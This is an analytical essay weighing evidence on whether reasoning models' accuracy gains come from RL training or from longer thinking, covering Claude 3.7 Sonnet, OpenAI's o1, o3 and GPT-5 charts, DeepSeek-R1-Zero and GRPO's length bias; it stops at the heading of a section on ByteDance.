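MATH level 5 consists of high-school competition problems, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the harder AIME contest. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

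These shifts look larger when stated as savings in tokens. On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's, so 28 points over that range is a slope of about 19 points per tenfold increase in length. At that slope, a 6-point shift means 3.7 Sonnet could match its predecessor's score with about half the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, the answers grew more than 10-fold for 15 points. Because that slope is flatter, the 9-point shift means 3.7 Sonnet could match its predecessor with a quarter of the tokens or fewer.

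These figures depend on extending the line slightly beyond the data. Even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so all of its points lie to the right of the older model's. To measure the gap on MATH, Ord had to extend the newer model's line to the left by a factor of 2. The line falls by about 6 points over that distance, which is as much as the shift itself. If the true curve flattens out at short lengths, the newer model would score above the line there, and the shift would be larger.

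Ord checked for this on OTIS Mock AIME, where some scores are so close to the limits of the scale that a straight line is doubtful. He replaced the line with various S-curves, and with every one the shift was still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking. The exact figure of 92 percent is doubtful, however.

The line also joins answers given in two modes, thinking on and thinking off, which is a less visible problem. Ma and colleagues found that a model can score very differently at the same length depending on whether it uses its thinking section. The thinking-off point may therefore not lie on the curve for short answers with thinking on, so a line through all the points may not fit either mode well.

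### Where the even split comes from

Ho and Berg's measure of the value of reasoning training, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much more pre-training computation the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score.

The calculation starts with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, for which Ho and Berg had estimates of training compute as well as benchmark scores. They fitted an S-curve $h$ that predicts the score from the compute. They then read the curve backwards, from the score the reasoning model achieved to the compute that would have produced it, and divided by the compute of the non-reasoning model:

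$$\text{CEG} = \frac{h^{-1}(\text{score of the reasoning model})}{\text{training compute of the non-reasoning model}}.$$

GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of OpenAI's o1, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. For 3.7 Sonnet, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

To split the gain between training and thinking, Ho and Berg calculated it twice, first from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, then from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. Both versions of 3.7 Sonnet have the same weights, so dividing the second gain by the first gives the part that comes from thinking. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a 10-fold gain is about 3.2-fold from training and 3.2-fold from thinking.

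Much of the disagreement with Ord comes from results with thinking turned off. A reasoning model in this mode can still work through a problem in its visible answer, so its lead over its predecessor doesn't prove that RL made it smarter, though people often take it as proof. Ho and Berg found that 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and that turning thinking on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. They mention the longer thinking-off answers as a source of uncertainty but attribute the whole gain with thinking off to training.

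Ord's line for MATH rises 6 points when length doubles and 9 when it triples. If the thinking-off point lies on the line, 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off beats 3.5 Sonnet by 12 to 15 points, of which 6 are a shift at equal length and the other 6 to 9 come from longer output. Attributing all 12 to 15 points to training would raise training's share of the 34-point gain from 18 percent to between 35 and 44 percent.

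The split of the gain between training and thinking also depends on whether it is measured in accuracy or in pre-training compute. On an S-curve, moving from 90 to 95 percent accuracy takes far more compute than moving from 50 to 55, so measuring in compute gives extra weight to whichever part of the gain falls near the top or bottom of the curve. That could be the part from training or the part from thinking, depending on the scores.

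Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. The total depends on how long the tester lets the model think, and with a 64,000-token budget the gain on OTIS Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg also left out other improvements in algorithms, and the benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data. Ord's method is better for the narrower question of what 3.7 Sonnet gains at 3.5 Sonnet's length, because Ord at least tries to hold length constant. In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI disputes how long the extra cost will last but accepts his core observation that gains from RL come largely with longer chains of thought.

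### The old model's missing score

Ord changes the model first and the amount of thinking second, so he attributes the whole interaction term to longer thinking. Reversing the order would require the score that 3.5 Sonnet would get on MATH if it wrote 30 times as much, but his data contain only one point for that model.

The table shows how much depends on that score.

| Gain of 3.5 Sonnet from writing 30 times as much | Shift, model changed first | Shift, length changed first | Average of the two orders |
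|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6 | 34 | 20 |
| 14 points | 6 | 20 | 13 |
| 28 points | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the old model's curve is parallel to the new model's, longer thinking accounts for 28 of the 34 points, whether it is counted before or after training. If the old curve is flat, counting longer thinking first credits all 34 points to training, because the extra tokens would have been useless without it. Averaging the two orders would still give training 59 percent of the gain.

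Some evidence suggests the old curve was fairly flat. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), researchers used "Wait" to lengthen the answers of a model that had not been trained in long reasoning. The extra tokens did not improve accuracy, and the model frequently repeated the same conclusion in a loop. *L1* (2025) reports a similar difference when models use their tokens for many answers instead of one long one. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Math, a small mathematics model, barely gained from majority voting, while an RL-trained model that wrote answers of about the same length gained a lot.

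Neither experiment used 3.5 Sonnet, and inserting "Wait" is a crude way to make a model think longer, so a curve that is flat under that method could rise with a better prompt. Still, I would not expect an ordinary chat model from 2024 to gain 28 points from using 30 times as many tokens, so the parallel-curve row of the table is probably the least realistic of the three.

Ord's figures are more reliable as a statement about cost. A user who keeps answers as short as 3.5 Sonnet's gets about 6 of the 34 points on MATH, and has to pay for up to 30 times as many tokens on every question to get the rest. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns that a rise in token use doesn't always mean a rise in cost relative to a person's, since a model doing a week of human work will naturally write more than one doing an hour's. That objection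 applies to claims about AI progress in general, where the tasks have grown, but it has less force here because both Sonnets answered the same questions.

### Was Claude 3.5 Sonnet the starting point?

Both analyses assume that Anthropic made 3.7 Sonnet by applying reasoning training to 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence for this is weak. Anthropic describes 3.7 Sonnet's standard mode as "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which could equally mean that it follows 3.5 Sonnet in the product line or that it was trained from 3.5 Sonnet's weights.

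The training data cutoffs suggest that more than RL changed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff of April 2024 for 3.5 Sonnet and November 2024 for 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic may have continued pre-training the old model on newer text or started from a different one.

Ord argues that if 3.7 Sonnet started from a better model, some of the 6-point shift on MATH came from that model, so the part due to RL is even smaller, which only helps his conclusion. This is right for the shift at the old length. But the starting model could also account for some of the other 28 points, since a better model might make better use of long answers.

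Using 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as the baseline wouldn't solve the problem, because that model has already had the reasoning training. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes this limitation in its own comparison of Claude with thinking on and off, and suggests repeating the work with models whose base versions are public.

### Comparisons with a known base model

Several groups have since compared trained models with a published base model, which has only been pre-trained. None of these comparisons repeats Ord's calculation exactly, but the starting point is known in each.

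In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to imitate a larger model. One copy of each learned from the larger model's short answers, and another from its full reasoning on the same prompts. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45 percent after training on short answers and 66 percent after training on reasoning. These results carry over only loosely to the first reasoning models, because those were trained with RL rather than imitation.

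However, the reasoning models' outputs were 7 to 15 times as long. Boizard and colleagues also compared models at equal computation per answer, which allowed the short-answer models to be larger. In most settings, the reasoning models then lost their advantage. They remained competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, at 7 billion parameters and above. This agrees with Ord's point about cost, but the comparison is between long thinking and a larger model, not between different lengths of thinking in the same model.

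Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, and the average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. Moving along a single curve that rises 31 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens would produce the same gain, so these two measurements alone can't show how much of it came from a shift in the curve.

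They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4 percent of the tokens, but it recovered 90 percent of the gain and lengthened the answers to 6,217 tokens. Because the same few token choices raised both accuracy and length, it is hard to treat the choices and the length as separate causes of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain. They warn that these shares overlap and shouldn't be added up.

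Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test at equal length in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They mainly studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model with a public RL-trained version. On MATH-500, the base model scored 42 percent and the RL version 75 percent. When the researchers fixed the first two tokens of the base model's answer, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay", it scored 78 percent with no change to its weights.

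The average answer grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, a factor of 1.4. To gain 36 points from that much extra length, the model would need a slope of about 250 points per tenfold increase in tokens, far steeper than any curve discussed so far. Wang and colleagues also cut the answers at equal token budgets and rescored them. The answers with the fixed opening were ahead from 1,000 tokens onwards and reached the RL model's accuracy at about half the budget. Some other openings made the model write twice as much and score worse than with no fixed opening.

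Nearly all of this gain is therefore an upward shift, the opposite of Ord's result on MATH. But a different opening produced this shift without any training. RL seems to have achieved much the same thing by making the good opening more common. In the researchers' own RL run, its probability rose from 14 to 65 percent. The size of the shift from RL depends on which base-model curve it is compared with. The released RL model scores 33 points higher than the base model with no fixed opening, but 3 points lower than the base model with the good opening.

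The result may not hold widely. Olmo's training data already included synthetic examples of long reasoning, 83 percent of which began with "Okay", and the researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. On the harder AIME problems, the single opening word in the Qwen3-4B experiment recovered only about a third of the gain. The good opening also made Olmo's answers only 1.4 times as long, while 3.7 Sonnet's became up to 30 times as long, which left far more room for a gain from length.

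## What do OpenAI's published curves show?

Comparing a reasoning model with its base model shows only the effect of going from no reasoning training to some. OpenAI has published charts that track its models through increasing amounts of RL and from one release to the next. Ord used them to estimate that ten times as much RL improves accuracy about as much as using three times as many tokens. The estimate describes the step from o1 to o3 reasonably well, but it is much less certain for larger steps, and the charts leave out important information.

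### The charts and their axes

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, contains two scatter plots of the model's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against compute, which is on a logarithmic scale. The first plot uses RL training compute, and each point is a checkpoint. The second uses test-time compute, the computation the model uses while answering. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so readers could see that accuracy rose but not how much compute it took.

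Ord judged by eye that the compute axis in each chart spans a factor of almost exactly 100, and a later version of the charts, with relative amounts of compute marked on the axes, confirmed this. He reads accuracy as rising over that range from about 33 to 66 percent in the training chart and from about 20 to 80 percent in the test-time chart. The slopes are therefore 16.5 and 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

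OpenAI showed a third chart in its launch video for o3 in April 2025. It plots AIME accuracy for o1 checkpoints over a 1,000-fold range of compute, then for o3 checkpoints over a further tenfold range. By Ord's reading, accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 percent across the whole range, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that the presenters explained nothing beyond the graph. Epoch AI infers that the horizontal axis shows RL compute, not total training compute. The weakest o1 checkpoint on the chart scored about 25 percent on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little compute in total, including pre-training, would probably fail at AIME. This reasoning is convincing, though nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the company counts as training compute.

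The remaining charts compare finished models, each tested at several levels of thinking. Ord measured the horizontal distance between the o1 and o3 curves on one chart, and between the o3 and GPT-5 curves on two others. Each time, the newer model's curve was about a factor of 3 to the left.

| Chart | Horizontal axis | Ord's reading |
|---|---|---|
| o1 during training | RL compute | 33 to 66% over a factor of 100 |
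| o1 at test time | Test-time compute | 20 to 80% over a factor of 100 |
| o1 and o3 during training | Probably RL compute | 26 to 88% over a factor of 10,000 |
| o1 against o3 | Probably cost | o3 about 3 times further left |
| o3 against GPT-5 | Tokens | GPT-5 about 3 times further left |

### Ten times the training for three times the thinking

Suppose a developer can multiply RL compute by $R$ or multiply the length of thinking by $T$. On straight lines, the two give the same gain in accuracy when

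$$b_{\text{RL}}\log_{10} R = b_{\text{think}}\log_{10} T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = R^{\,b_{\text{RL}}/b_{\text{think}}}.$$

Here $b_{\text{RL}}$ and $b_{\text{think}}$ are the slopes of the training chart and the test-time chart. Ord rounds their ratio to one half, which makes $T$ the square root of $R$. Multiplying RL compute by 10 then raises accuracy as much as multiplying thinking by 3.2, and multiplying RL compute by 10,000 raises it as much as multiplying thinking by 100. Since 100 times the thinking took o1 from 20 to 80 percent, Ord concludes that the same improvement through RL alone would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

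The unrounded slopes give a smaller number.

| Training slope used | Thinking worth 10 times the RL | RL needed to go from 20 to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 (o1 chart) | 3.5 times | 4,300 times |
| 15.5 (o1 and o3 chart) | 3.3 times | 7,400 times |
| 15 (Ord's rounding) | 3.2 times | 10,000 times |

The last column is very sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. If the gain on the o1 training chart were 30 points instead of 33, the estimate would be exactly 10,000, and if it were 36, about 2,200. The same errors move the middle column only between 3.2 and 4.0. The threefold figure is therefore fairly robust, but the 10,000-fold figure is good only to within a factor of several. Of the two estimates below 10,000, 7,400 is better supported because its chart covers almost the whole climb. The o1 chart covers only 33 points of it, so the 4,300 estimate involves extending the line past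 the data.

Scaling up RL can be worthwhile even if reaching the same accuracy through longer thinking would take a smaller proportional increase in compute. Ord gives an example in which RL brought total training compute to 1.01 times that of pre-training for o1, and 1.1 times for o3. The tenfold increase in RL compute would then have raised total training compute by about 9 percent, once. Getting the same accuracy through longer thinking would have tripled the compute used for every answer.

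The rate also rests on a single benchmark because, as far as Ord knew, OpenAI had published training curves only for AIME. The test-time slope has wider support. Ord finds a similar climb from 20 to 80 percent as test-time compute increases 100-fold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OTIS Mock AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He adds that other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80 percent or have a different slope, often a worse one.

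Using extra compute to draw many answers raises accuracy less than using it to think longer. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reports that o1 scored 74.4 percent with one answer and 83.3 percent with a majority vote over 64. The earlier o1-preview went from 44.6 to 56.7 percent. These are gains of about 5 and 7 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 30 for longer thinking. When a learned scoring program ranked 1,000 answers, o1 reached 93 percent, which is still only about 6 points per tenfold increase. At 7 points, matching the gain from ten times as much RL would take roughly 200 times as many answers, compared with about three times as much thinking.

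### Did OpenAI hold thinking time fixed?

The exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute is valid only if OpenAI gave every checkpoint in its training charts the same amount of test-time compute. If later checkpoints used more, part of the accuracy gain in those charts came from longer thinking, and a developer who paid for more RL would also have to pay for longer answers to get the full gain.

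OpenAI's o1 post reports that accuracy improves with both training and test-time compute, but it doesn't specify the test-time compute used in the training chart. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper on o1 and o3, reprints both charts and doesn't specify it either.

The other evidence is mixed. According to the o1 post, OpenAI evaluated o1 at the "maximal test-time compute setting" unless it specified otherwise. OpenAI could therefore control how much the model thought, and may have used the same setting for every checkpoint. But two checkpoints at the same setting can still write answers of very different lengths.

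The last point on the training chart doesn't match the maximal setting, either. Ord reads it at about 66 percent, while the finished o1 scored 74.4 percent on the 2024 AIME. The point may come from a checkpoint before the end of training, or OpenAI may have tested the model with less thinking. Going by the slope of the test-time chart, halving the thinking would lower the score by roughly 8 points. The questions may also have come from a different year's exam.

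At *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), an October event for OpenAI's online forum, an audience member asked how o1 should decide how much to think about a question. One of the researchers answered that the model decided for now, and that users might get a setting for it later. If each checkpoint also chose how much to think when OpenAI made the training chart, the chart shows a training trajectory.

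How much this matters depends on how fast the answers lengthened. Let $g$ be the factor by which they grow for each tenfold increase in RL compute. With slopes of 15.5 in training and 30 at test time, the true upward shift is

$$15.5 - 30\log_{10} g$$

points per tenfold increase in RL compute.

| Growth in length per tenfold RL compute | Upward shift | Leftward shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 points | 3.3 times |
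| 1.5 times | 10.2 points | 2.2 times |
| 2 times | 6.5 points | 1.6 times |
| 3.3 times | 0 points | None |

Growth of 3.3 times is plausible. Suppose answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, and each step generates the same number of answers. The compute needed for each step then rises in the same proportion, so total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. Ten times the compute allows 3.2 times as many steps, which makes the answers 3.2 times as long. If OpenAI tested checkpoints at those lengths, nearly the whole training slope would come from longer thinking.

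Answers growing longer during training could also explain why the training slope is half the test-time slope, even if OpenAI held answer length fixed in its tests. For example, accuracy could rise by 30 points for each tenfold increase in training steps but by only 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, because part of the extra compute goes into generating longer answers.

Published scores for successive models also don't show how much of a gain came from RL training and how much from longer thinking. Between o1-preview and o1, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by about 30 points. Based on the slopes in the o1 charts, that gain could come from 64 times as much RL compute at constant thinking length, 10 times as much thinking with no further training, or a combination such as 8 times the RL compute and 3 times the thinking.

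*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes large gains to RL but doesn't give token counts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and an early o3 checkpoint scored 22.8 points higher than o1. The paper credits the first gain to additional RL compute and notes that o3 had much more training compute.

The same paper does separate training from test-time methods for o1-ioi, a version of o1 made for a programming olympiad. On Codeforces, a contest site that rates its competitors, further RL on programming raised the model's rating by 134 points, from 1,673 to 1,807. The rating rose another 407 points, to 2,214, when engineers added a procedure that generated many solutions, tested them and chose which to submit.

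An early o3 checkpoint reached 2,724 without any such procedure, partly because o3 had learned to do some of this work in its chain of thought. On problems whose answers are hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared the output with that of its faster solution. RL taught o3 to do this, but the checking also takes extra tokens on each problem, so it is hard to separate how much of the gain over o1-ioi came from training and how much from thinking.

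### What the gap between o1 and o3 adds

Comparing o1 with o3 is the best available check on the training charts, because both models are shown at several levels of thinking. o3 had about ten times the RL compute of o1. If the training gains come only from shifting the accuracy-versus-token curve upward, o3 should match o1's accuracy with 3.3 to 3.5 times less thinking. Ord measured about 3 times less.

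The close match suggests that OpenAI held thinking time roughly constant in its training charts, or at least that answers did not get much longer from one checkpoint to the next. If answers had become 3.3 times as long with each tenfold increase in RL compute, the curves for o1 and o3 should nearly coincide. A gap of exactly 3 allows growth of only about 10 percent per tenfold increase. RL improved answers of the same length by roughly 15 points on AIME for each tenfold increase in compute.

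In its launch post for o3, OpenAI (2025) similarly claims, without giving numbers, that o3 performs better than o1 in ChatGPT at equal latency and cost. On the 2025 AIME, o3's cost-performance curve "strictly improves" on o1's, so o3 is better throughout the range OpenAI plotted.

However, those charts are headed "Cost vs performance", and Ord describes o3's trend as about 3 times cheaper, so the horizontal axis probably shows money. According to the software developer Simon Willison, o3 was somewhat cheaper per token than o1 at launch, so some of the saving comes from the lower price per token. If o3's price per token was two thirds of o1's, a threefold saving in cost would be only a twofold saving in tokens. By the formula above, answers would then lengthen by about 1.6 times per tenfold increase in RL, and longer thinking would account for about 6.5 of the 15.5 points.

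Other differences between o1 and o3 could move the estimate either way. For example, OpenAI trained o3 to use tools and to decide when to use them. Better training methods or a better starting model could account for some of the threefold gap. RL compute would then account for less of it, and the agreement between the two measurements would be partly a coincidence.

OpenAI also says it pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" on the way to o3. If the o3 points in the training chart include ten times as much thinking as the o1 points, the step from o1 to o3 combines the effects of both changes. Ord's straight line suggests that the o3 points don't include this extra thinking. The line puts the last o1 checkpoint at about 72 percent, and a further tenfold increase in RL alone would bring it to 88 percent, which is the final o3 checkpoint's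 score. Ten times as much thinking should have raised the score further. But accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so a flattening curve could have hidden much of the extra gain.

### The step to GPT-5

OpenAI did not say in its launch posts how much RL compute GPT-5 received, so the GPT-5 charts can't be used to test the exchange rate. Ord writes that the threefold gap would fit a tenfold increase in RL compute over o3. He derives the tenfold figure from the exchange rate, so the match is not independent evidence for the rate. A better pre-trained model, or twice the RL compute with a better training method, might also have moved the curve by a factor of 3.

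The gap itself is well supported. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) states that GPT-5 with thinking outperforms o3 on visual reasoning, programming and graduate-level science while using 50 to 80 percent fewer output tokens, a 2- to 5-fold reduction. Since GPT-5 also scored higher, the saving at equal accuracy would be larger.

At high effort, GPT-5 saves far fewer tokens, but its accuracy is also higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1 percent for o3, with 22 percent fewer output tokens and 45 percent fewer tool calls. Converting the 5.8-point lead into an equivalent saving in tokens requires a slope for the accuracy-versus-token curve. If accuracy rises 16 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, the higher score and the lower token use together equal a leftward shift of the curve by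 a factor of 3, in line with Ord's measurement. If it rises 30 points, the shift is a factor of 2.

OpenAI also gave GPT-5, but not o3, a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI explains that the same prompt did not help o3. This is a reasonable way to show each model at its best, but it means the comparison changes both the prompt and the model.

Token use depends on the effort setting as well as the model. Artificial Analysis (2025), an outside firm, ran GPT-5 and o3 on its own collection of benchmarks. GPT-5 used 82 million tokens at high effort and 3.5 million at minimal effort, while o3 used 50 million. A newer model can need fewer tokens than an older one to reach the same accuracy and still use more at its top setting, so these totals don't measure how far the curve shifted left.

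GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the charts described here cover only OpenAI's first year of reasoning models.

### How far to trust the exchange rate

Epoch AI's reply to Ord also discusses the exchange rate. Epoch AI agrees that extra thinking often seems a more efficient use of compute than extra RL for tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking. It objects mainly to the 10,000-fold figure, which it would treat "with a grain of salt".

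Its first reason is that Ord read slopes off a handful of points on axes without numbers, and that such slopes often depend on details outsiders can't see. The complaint about the axes is only partly justified, because one version of the o1 charts marks relative compute, which is enough to calculate a slope. Absolute amounts of compute would be needed to work out what the next tenfold increase would cost, but not to compare the two slopes. The complaint about the number of points is harder to answer. The o3 chart extends the range a hundredfold, but it comes from the same company and the same kind of exam. For other companies, Ord offers little beyond the observation that their models perform about as well as OpenAI's, which suggests that none of them gets notably more from RL.

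Epoch AI's second reason is that training methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. RL was still a small share of training compute then, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI expects that better and more varied training tasks have since raised the slope. It cites ScaleRL, an RL recipe with more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scale. If $b_{\text{RL}}$ doubled to about 30, matching the slope for thinking, ten times the RL would raise accuracy as much as ten times the thinking, and going from 20 to 80 percent would take 100 times the RL instead of 10,000 times.

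If OpenAI's methods improved between o1 and o3, some of the rise in the o3 training chart came from those improvements, so the published slope may overstate what more compute alone did with the methods of 2024. It may also understate what more compute does with today's methods.

Critics of Ord's essay have raised a different objection. More training may increase the maximum accuracy a model can reach at very long thinking times, and an exchange rate measured on the middle of the accuracy-versus-token curve leaves that gain out.

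In the o3 training chart, the weakest checkpoint scored about 26 percent with a ten-thousandth of the final RL compute. If the exchange rate held over that whole range, this checkpoint could match the final score of 88 percent by thinking 100 times as long. OpenAI has not published such a test, but the checkpoint would probably fail. The earlier experiments with "Wait" showed that a model without training in long reasoning may just repeat itself when forced to continue. The rate is more likely to hold between two models that already reason well, such as o1 and o3, because both can use the extra tokens.

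Ord accepts much of this. He writes that enabling longer chains of thought may turn out to be RL's most important legacy for language models, though users have to pay for the extra length each time. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to credit RL with the accuracy that later models gain from thinking longer than earlier models usefully could. The critics include that gain, while the exchange rate covers only what RL adds at a given length.

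## What do DeepSeek's and ByteDance's training runs show when accuracy and length rise together?

DeepSeek published both accuracy and answer length for its first reasoning model, whereas OpenAI's charts leave out the length of each checkpoint's answers. Researchers at ByteDance plotted accuracy directly against length. In both cases, the two rose together during training. Neither result shows how well an early checkpoint would do if it wrote as much as a late one, and some of the extra length may be a side effect of the training formula.

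### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's two plots

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the predecessor to R1, by applying RL to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model put its working between the required markers, but not on the length of the response.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, plots accuracy and response length separately against the number of training steps. Pass@1 accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 16 answers per question, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Average response length on the training questions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

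The peer-reviewed version in *Nature* gives a final score of 77.9 percent, as does a press release from Nature Asia. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* dates the *Nature* version to September 17, 2025. The extra 7 points could come from further training, longer answers or both, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Since both plots have training steps on the horizontal axis, a reader can pair each checkpoint's accuracy with its length and draw a training trajectory. The pairing is imperfect because DeepSeek measured accuracy on AIME but length on the training questions. AIME answers are probably longer than the average training answer. If they were always twice as long, the trajectory would sit further right but keep its slope. If the model learned to use extra tokens mainly on hard questions, the true trajectory would be flatter.

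Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave the same 500 problems from the MATH dataset to the base model and to the finished R1-Zero. They compared the average length of the two models' answers, leaving out those that hit the length limit.

| Answers | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
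| Wrongly formatted | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

If AIME answers also grew eightfold, accuracy in the original paper's training run rose 55 points over that growth, or 61 points per tenfold increase in length. Very different accuracy-versus-token curves would fit that rise.

| Slope of each checkpoint's own curve | Gain from longer answers | Upward shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 55 points |
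| 30 | 27 points | 28 points |
| 61 | 55 points | 0 points |

The middle row uses the slope that Ord read off OpenAI's test-time chart for o1. In the last row, the base model could have scored 71 percent before any RL by writing eight times as much. That is unlikely, given the earlier experiments with "Wait", but the plots don't rule it out because they include no early checkpoint forced to write thousands of tokens and no late one stopped after a few hundred. Getting those scores requires a test at equal lengths, like the one Wang and colleagues ran on Olmo or the T1 experiments with several RL checkpoints.

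An early checkpoint's longest answers don't show how accurate it would be if it had to think longer. *Re²* (2026) reports that among 128 answers to each problem, longer ones were less likely to be right, both across the whole dataset and on individual problems. One reason may be that an answer runs long when the attempt has gone wrong. For most wrong answers, the model was significantly less accurate when it continued from just the first 20 percent of the text than when it started fresh. So accuracy can rise with length from one checkpoint to the next while it falls with length among the answers of a single checkpoint. The rise across checkpoints doesn't show what longer thinking would do for the same model either.

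The gains also differed by difficulty. In the journal version, accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 55 to 90 percent, while accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95 percent early and stayed there. If answers to easy questions kept getting longer after that, the extra tokens improved accuracy very little. DeepSeek acknowledges that the finished R1 still generates more reasoning than some simple questions need.

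### How the training formula lengthens wrong answers

DeepSeek describes the growth in length as "an intrinsic development within the model" and links it to habits such as rechecking earlier steps. For the journal version, its researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "verify" and "mistake", and found 5 to 7 times as many by the end of training as at the start. But if the answers became about eight times as long, as they did on MATH, these words became no more common per page. "Wait" is better evidence of a new habit, because it was nearly absent early in training and surged only after about step 8,000.

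Liu and colleagues found another possible cause of longer answers in the training method itself, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$. It divides the difference by the standard deviation $s$ of the rewards to get the answer's advantage $A_i$, and then spreads that advantage evenly over the answer's $|o_i|$ tokens. Leaving out the terms that limit the size of each update, every token in answer $i$ gets the weight

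$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

A positive weight makes a token more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. If one answer in a group of four is right, each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If one of those wrong answers has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, training pushes down each token of the short one ten times as hard. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among right answers, it reinforces each token of the short ones more strongly.

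*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the overall effect favours longer responses when the model's accuracy is low and shorter ones when it is high. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly predicts that training on hard questions will lengthen a model's answers until it can solve most of them. In experiments for *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

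To test the effect, Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO, and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions with each version. At first, length rose along with reward in both runs. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with ordinary GRPO, and their accuracy was similar.

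Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL method than GRPO, can have the same problem. Its formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. Two of these came from well-known attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, so the growth in length those projects reported is not independent evidence that RL teaches models to think longer.

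Researchers disagree about how much the division by length matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that it has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, and that it matters more in GSPO, a related method that adjusts whole answers instead of single tokens. Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence because they compared runs with and without the division. However, they changed two terms at once and used small models, so the effect on a model of R1-Zero's size is unknown.

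The formula is unlikely to explain all of R1-Zero's growth. Its right answers became eight times as long, although GRPO favours short right answers. Some of that increase may come from the model learning to solve harder questions, which need longer answers. But even the base model's wrong answers averaged only 1,039 characters, about a fifth of the length of R1-Zero's right ones. A push towards longer wrong answers could also lengthen right ones, because the model can't predict which answers will be wrong. Still, length also grew under Dr. GRPO, so some of the growth probably reflects useful reasoning.

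Longer wrong answers move a training checkpoint to the right on the graph without raising its accuracy. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and average 4,000 tokens, while the average wrong answer grows from 6,000 to 10,000. The overall average rises from 5,000 to 7,000 tokens and accuracy stays at 50 percent. On the graph, longer thinking seems to have stopped improving accuracy, although the right answers haven't become any longer.

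When Liu and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to train a Llama model that had received extra mathematical pre-training, both accuracy and response length rose. They warn that this "double-increase" can be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning when GRPO's formula may be causing the extra length.

### ByteDance's straight line

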